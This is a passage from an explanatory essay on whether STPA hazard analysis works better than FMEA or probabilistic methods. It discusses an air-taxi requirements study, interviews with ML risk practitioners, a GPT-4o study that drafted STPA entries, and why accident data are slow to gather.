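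This estimate is usually too low because teams with similar training tend to miss the same things. If neither team thinks of a bag strap caught in a train door, the calculation doesn't account for it.

### Are the requirements better?

There is less evidence for this claim, because researchers mostly count requirements instead of testing them. None of the comparisons above included a direct test, which would give one design team the requirements from an FMEA and another team those from STPA, then compare how often the finished systems reach a hazardous state in a simulator.

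The number of requirements an analysis produces can also be misleading. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, an analysis of electric air taxis by the University of Warwick and the UK Civil Aviation Authority produced 432 requirements, but only 202 remained after the team merged duplicates. Duplicates arose because the same requirement often prevents several unsafe control actions. Repeating a requirement helps with traceability, but it doesn't make the aircraft any safer.

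The aviation authority used the work in a publication that identifies more than 50 high-priority areas for new regulation.

#### How the air taxi team set priorities

The team first ranked the unsafe control actions by severity, the influence of the controller and expert judgement. They looked for loss scenarios only in the top two of five priority bands. Experts then rated each requirement on four factors:

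| Factor | Weight | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Type of measure | 0.40 | A design change that removes the cause, with training and procedures scoring lowest |
| Existing regulation | 0.30 | No regulation covers the requirement |
| Time | 0.15 | Little effort |
| Cost | 0.15 | Low cost |

The team varied the ratings by up to 10% in repeated random simulations to see how much the ranking depended on their exact values. They scored each requirement by combining its average rank with how much that rank changed, then multiplied the score by the priority of the unsafe control action behind the requirement.

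Some requirements kept the same position throughout, but others moved by more than five places between two simulations. The team recommends looking more closely at the ones that moved this much. Comparing simulations is useful for finding unstable rankings, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

The weights suit a regulator looking for gaps. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a cheap, quick training course that no regulation requires scores 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.60. An expensive, slow redesign that removes a cause completely scores only 0.40 if a regulation already requires it. An air taxi company that used this ranking might put off the redesign, even though the regulation protects no one until the company complies.

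A more serious problem is that the danger score can be zero for a severe unsafe control action. The published figures match a formula that multiplies severity and influence by 1 − *e*/100, where *e* is the expert score and lower values are more urgent. Any unsafe control action with an expert score above 100 therefore gets zero, however severe it is. This happens to 4 of the 15 requirements in the published example, including one whose severity and influence score is the joint highest in the table. A team should check requirements that score zero by hand.

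*A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* derives its framework from a single case study and acknowledges that the framework still needs to be tested on other systems.

### Lists or probabilities?

Critics of STPA object that a long list without probabilities doesn't help engineers decide what to fix first. The NRC asks what can go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is, but STPA does not estimate likelihood. Suppose two flaws could each destroy an aircraft, one about once in 1,000 flights and the other once in 100 million. If the company can fix only one this year, it can't choose between them by severity alone.

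Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities for software errors and flawed requirements are invented. In his 2012 report, Thomas makes a similar case about human error. Engineers often have no data on rare mistakes, so they ask experts, whose estimates vary widely and are usually overconfident. Methods for reducing these biases may make the experts agree more without showing that they are right. Simulators help only partly, because an operator in a simulator doesn't face the fear or the consequences of a real emergency. Analysts often leave software errors out of the fault tree or put them in a single box labelled "software failure".

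This reply is convincing when nobody has found the flaw yet. In 1998, an expert might have given the lander's software a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting the engines too early. That number would have described the expert's confidence in the programmers, because the software either contained the necessary line of code or didn't.

It is much less convincing for a trained model. A tester can count how often a detector misses pedestrians, and the earlier calculations of permitted miss rates depend on such counts. The resulting rate is based on observation, although it applies only to conditions like those in the test. Testers can also measure failure rates for some conventional software, if they can run it on a realistic sample of inputs.

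Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove subjective numbers. The air taxi team used expert scores and weights instead, and nobody can check whether 0.40 is the right weight for the type of measure. Teams don't need a probability for a flaw they can fix in an afternoon, but when they have to set priorities they will use some kind of number, so it is better to use measured numbers where they exist and label the rest as judgement.

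Nuclear engineers are combining STPA with probabilistic risk assessment. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, applies STPA within the risk assessment of Finland's Loviisa plant. At a forum that Thomas describes, NRC staff called the two approaches complementary, noting that probabilistic assessments usually describe a typical state of the plant and have modelled software only very simply. Engineers can use STPA to find events missing from such an assessment, then add probabilities where they have data.

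### Would developers use it?

A method that finds more hazards helps little if developers don't use it. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. They spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then asked for first impressions.

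The participants liked the structure of both methods, since their own risk reviews were often improvised. They valued STPA for starting with the people affected and what they could lose, and for listing four ways a command can be unsafe. They also thought it would help them see how a model fits into a larger decision.

Their objections mostly concerned the companies they worked for:

- *Time.* Teams already had to build test data in a month, and some fixes took months or years.
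- *Expertise.* Many had used something like FMEA, but STPA was unfamiliar. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".
- *Incentives.* Companies reward product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers. People who find risks often have no authority to make anyone fix them.

Some participants also doubted that anyone could draw a control structure for the inside of a model, or analyse a general-purpose model without knowing what it would be used for.

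These interviews are good evidence about obstacles, because the participants knew their own companies well, but weak evidence about STPA itself, since five minutes is not enough to learn it and only two of the 30 were engineers. Participants wanted concrete evidence that STPA works before investing in it, but that evidence is hard to collect until companies use the method on real products. Someone therefore has to try it first, probably with public funding or because a regulator requires it.

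### Can a language model do the work?

STPA takes time partly because its tables grow quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that 20 commands with four possible errors each can produce 80 unsafe control actions, and four types of scenario for each of those make 320. They gave the 2024 model GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes with lists of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA then rated the results:

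| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The result in the second row looks inflated. The list of hazards included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to these. One was that a satellite communication error prevents data collection, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the study defines an output as incorrect if it doesn't concern the system. Not counting those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios (54%) were useful.

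Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite similar earlier results. Less than half of a model's output was correct in one study, and about half was correct in another. Even some of the relevant scenarios are weak. For example, "Structural failure of aircraft wing" gives a single cause without an explanation, which Leveson and Thomas call the most common mistake.

The model did better at checking links between losses and hazards. On 75 pairs from the handbook's examples, it found every link in the handbook. It also suggested extra links, and only half of its suggestions for the radiation therapy example matched the handbook. But some of the extra links were right, such as the one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and the loss that covers injury to non-patients. Checking these links seems a good use for a language model, because a person can check each suggestion in seconds.

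Raeisdanaei and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe control actions the model missed, although omissions matter more for safety than useless entries. If the brakes had 80 unsafe control actions, for example, the 39 useful entries would cover less than half of them. The model may also have seen the handbook during training, so it could do worse on an unpublished design. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but the study's ratings show that the people checking the output can be too generous.

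The study assumes that an engineer will reject bad entries and add missing ones. It cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found the results unreliable without human intervention. But the study did not compare an engineer working alone with one who starts from the model's list. Noticing a missing entry is harder than deleting a wrong one, especially when the list is long and confidently worded. For the hiking-trail chatbot, a model produced over a thousand hazards in minutes, more than most teams would read carefully. It would probably be safer for engineers to write their own list first and then use the model to look for gaps.

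### Do fewer accidents follow?

There seem to be no published data showing that systems analysed with STPA have fewer accidents than similar systems analysed another way. Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but they offer no figures of their own.

Airline flying has become much safer since the 1960s. That is some evidence for the whole system of hazard analysis, testing and regulation, but little evidence for STPA, which Leveson has developed only since 2004. Designers relied on fault trees and FMEA for most of the period since the 1960s. Engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation also improved. Rismani and colleagues note that carmakers and medical device companies adopted safety engineering along with changes in regulation and in their own organisations, so it is hard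 to tell which change prevented which accidents.

Direct comparisons are also very slow because accidents are rare. Suppose a machine has one serious accident per 10 million hours, and a better hazard analysis would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 50 accidents in one group and 25 in the other. That would take around 500 million hours per group, or almost six years with 10,000 machines per group running day and night. The groups would have to differ only in their hazard analysis, and developers could not update the design during the study, which would rule out models they retrain every few months.

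Companies don't choose their methods at random. A company that pays for a second hazard analysis may also test more thoroughly and hire better engineers, which would make the method look effective even if it added nothing. If companies use STPA mainly on their most complicated and dangerous products, it could look less effective than it is.

Researchers could measure something more common than accidents, such as hazardous states in simulation or design flaws that engineers find after release. In the missile defence case, for example, the military delayed deployment because of the flaws. But nobody knows how many of the flaws that are fixed in time would have caused an accident.
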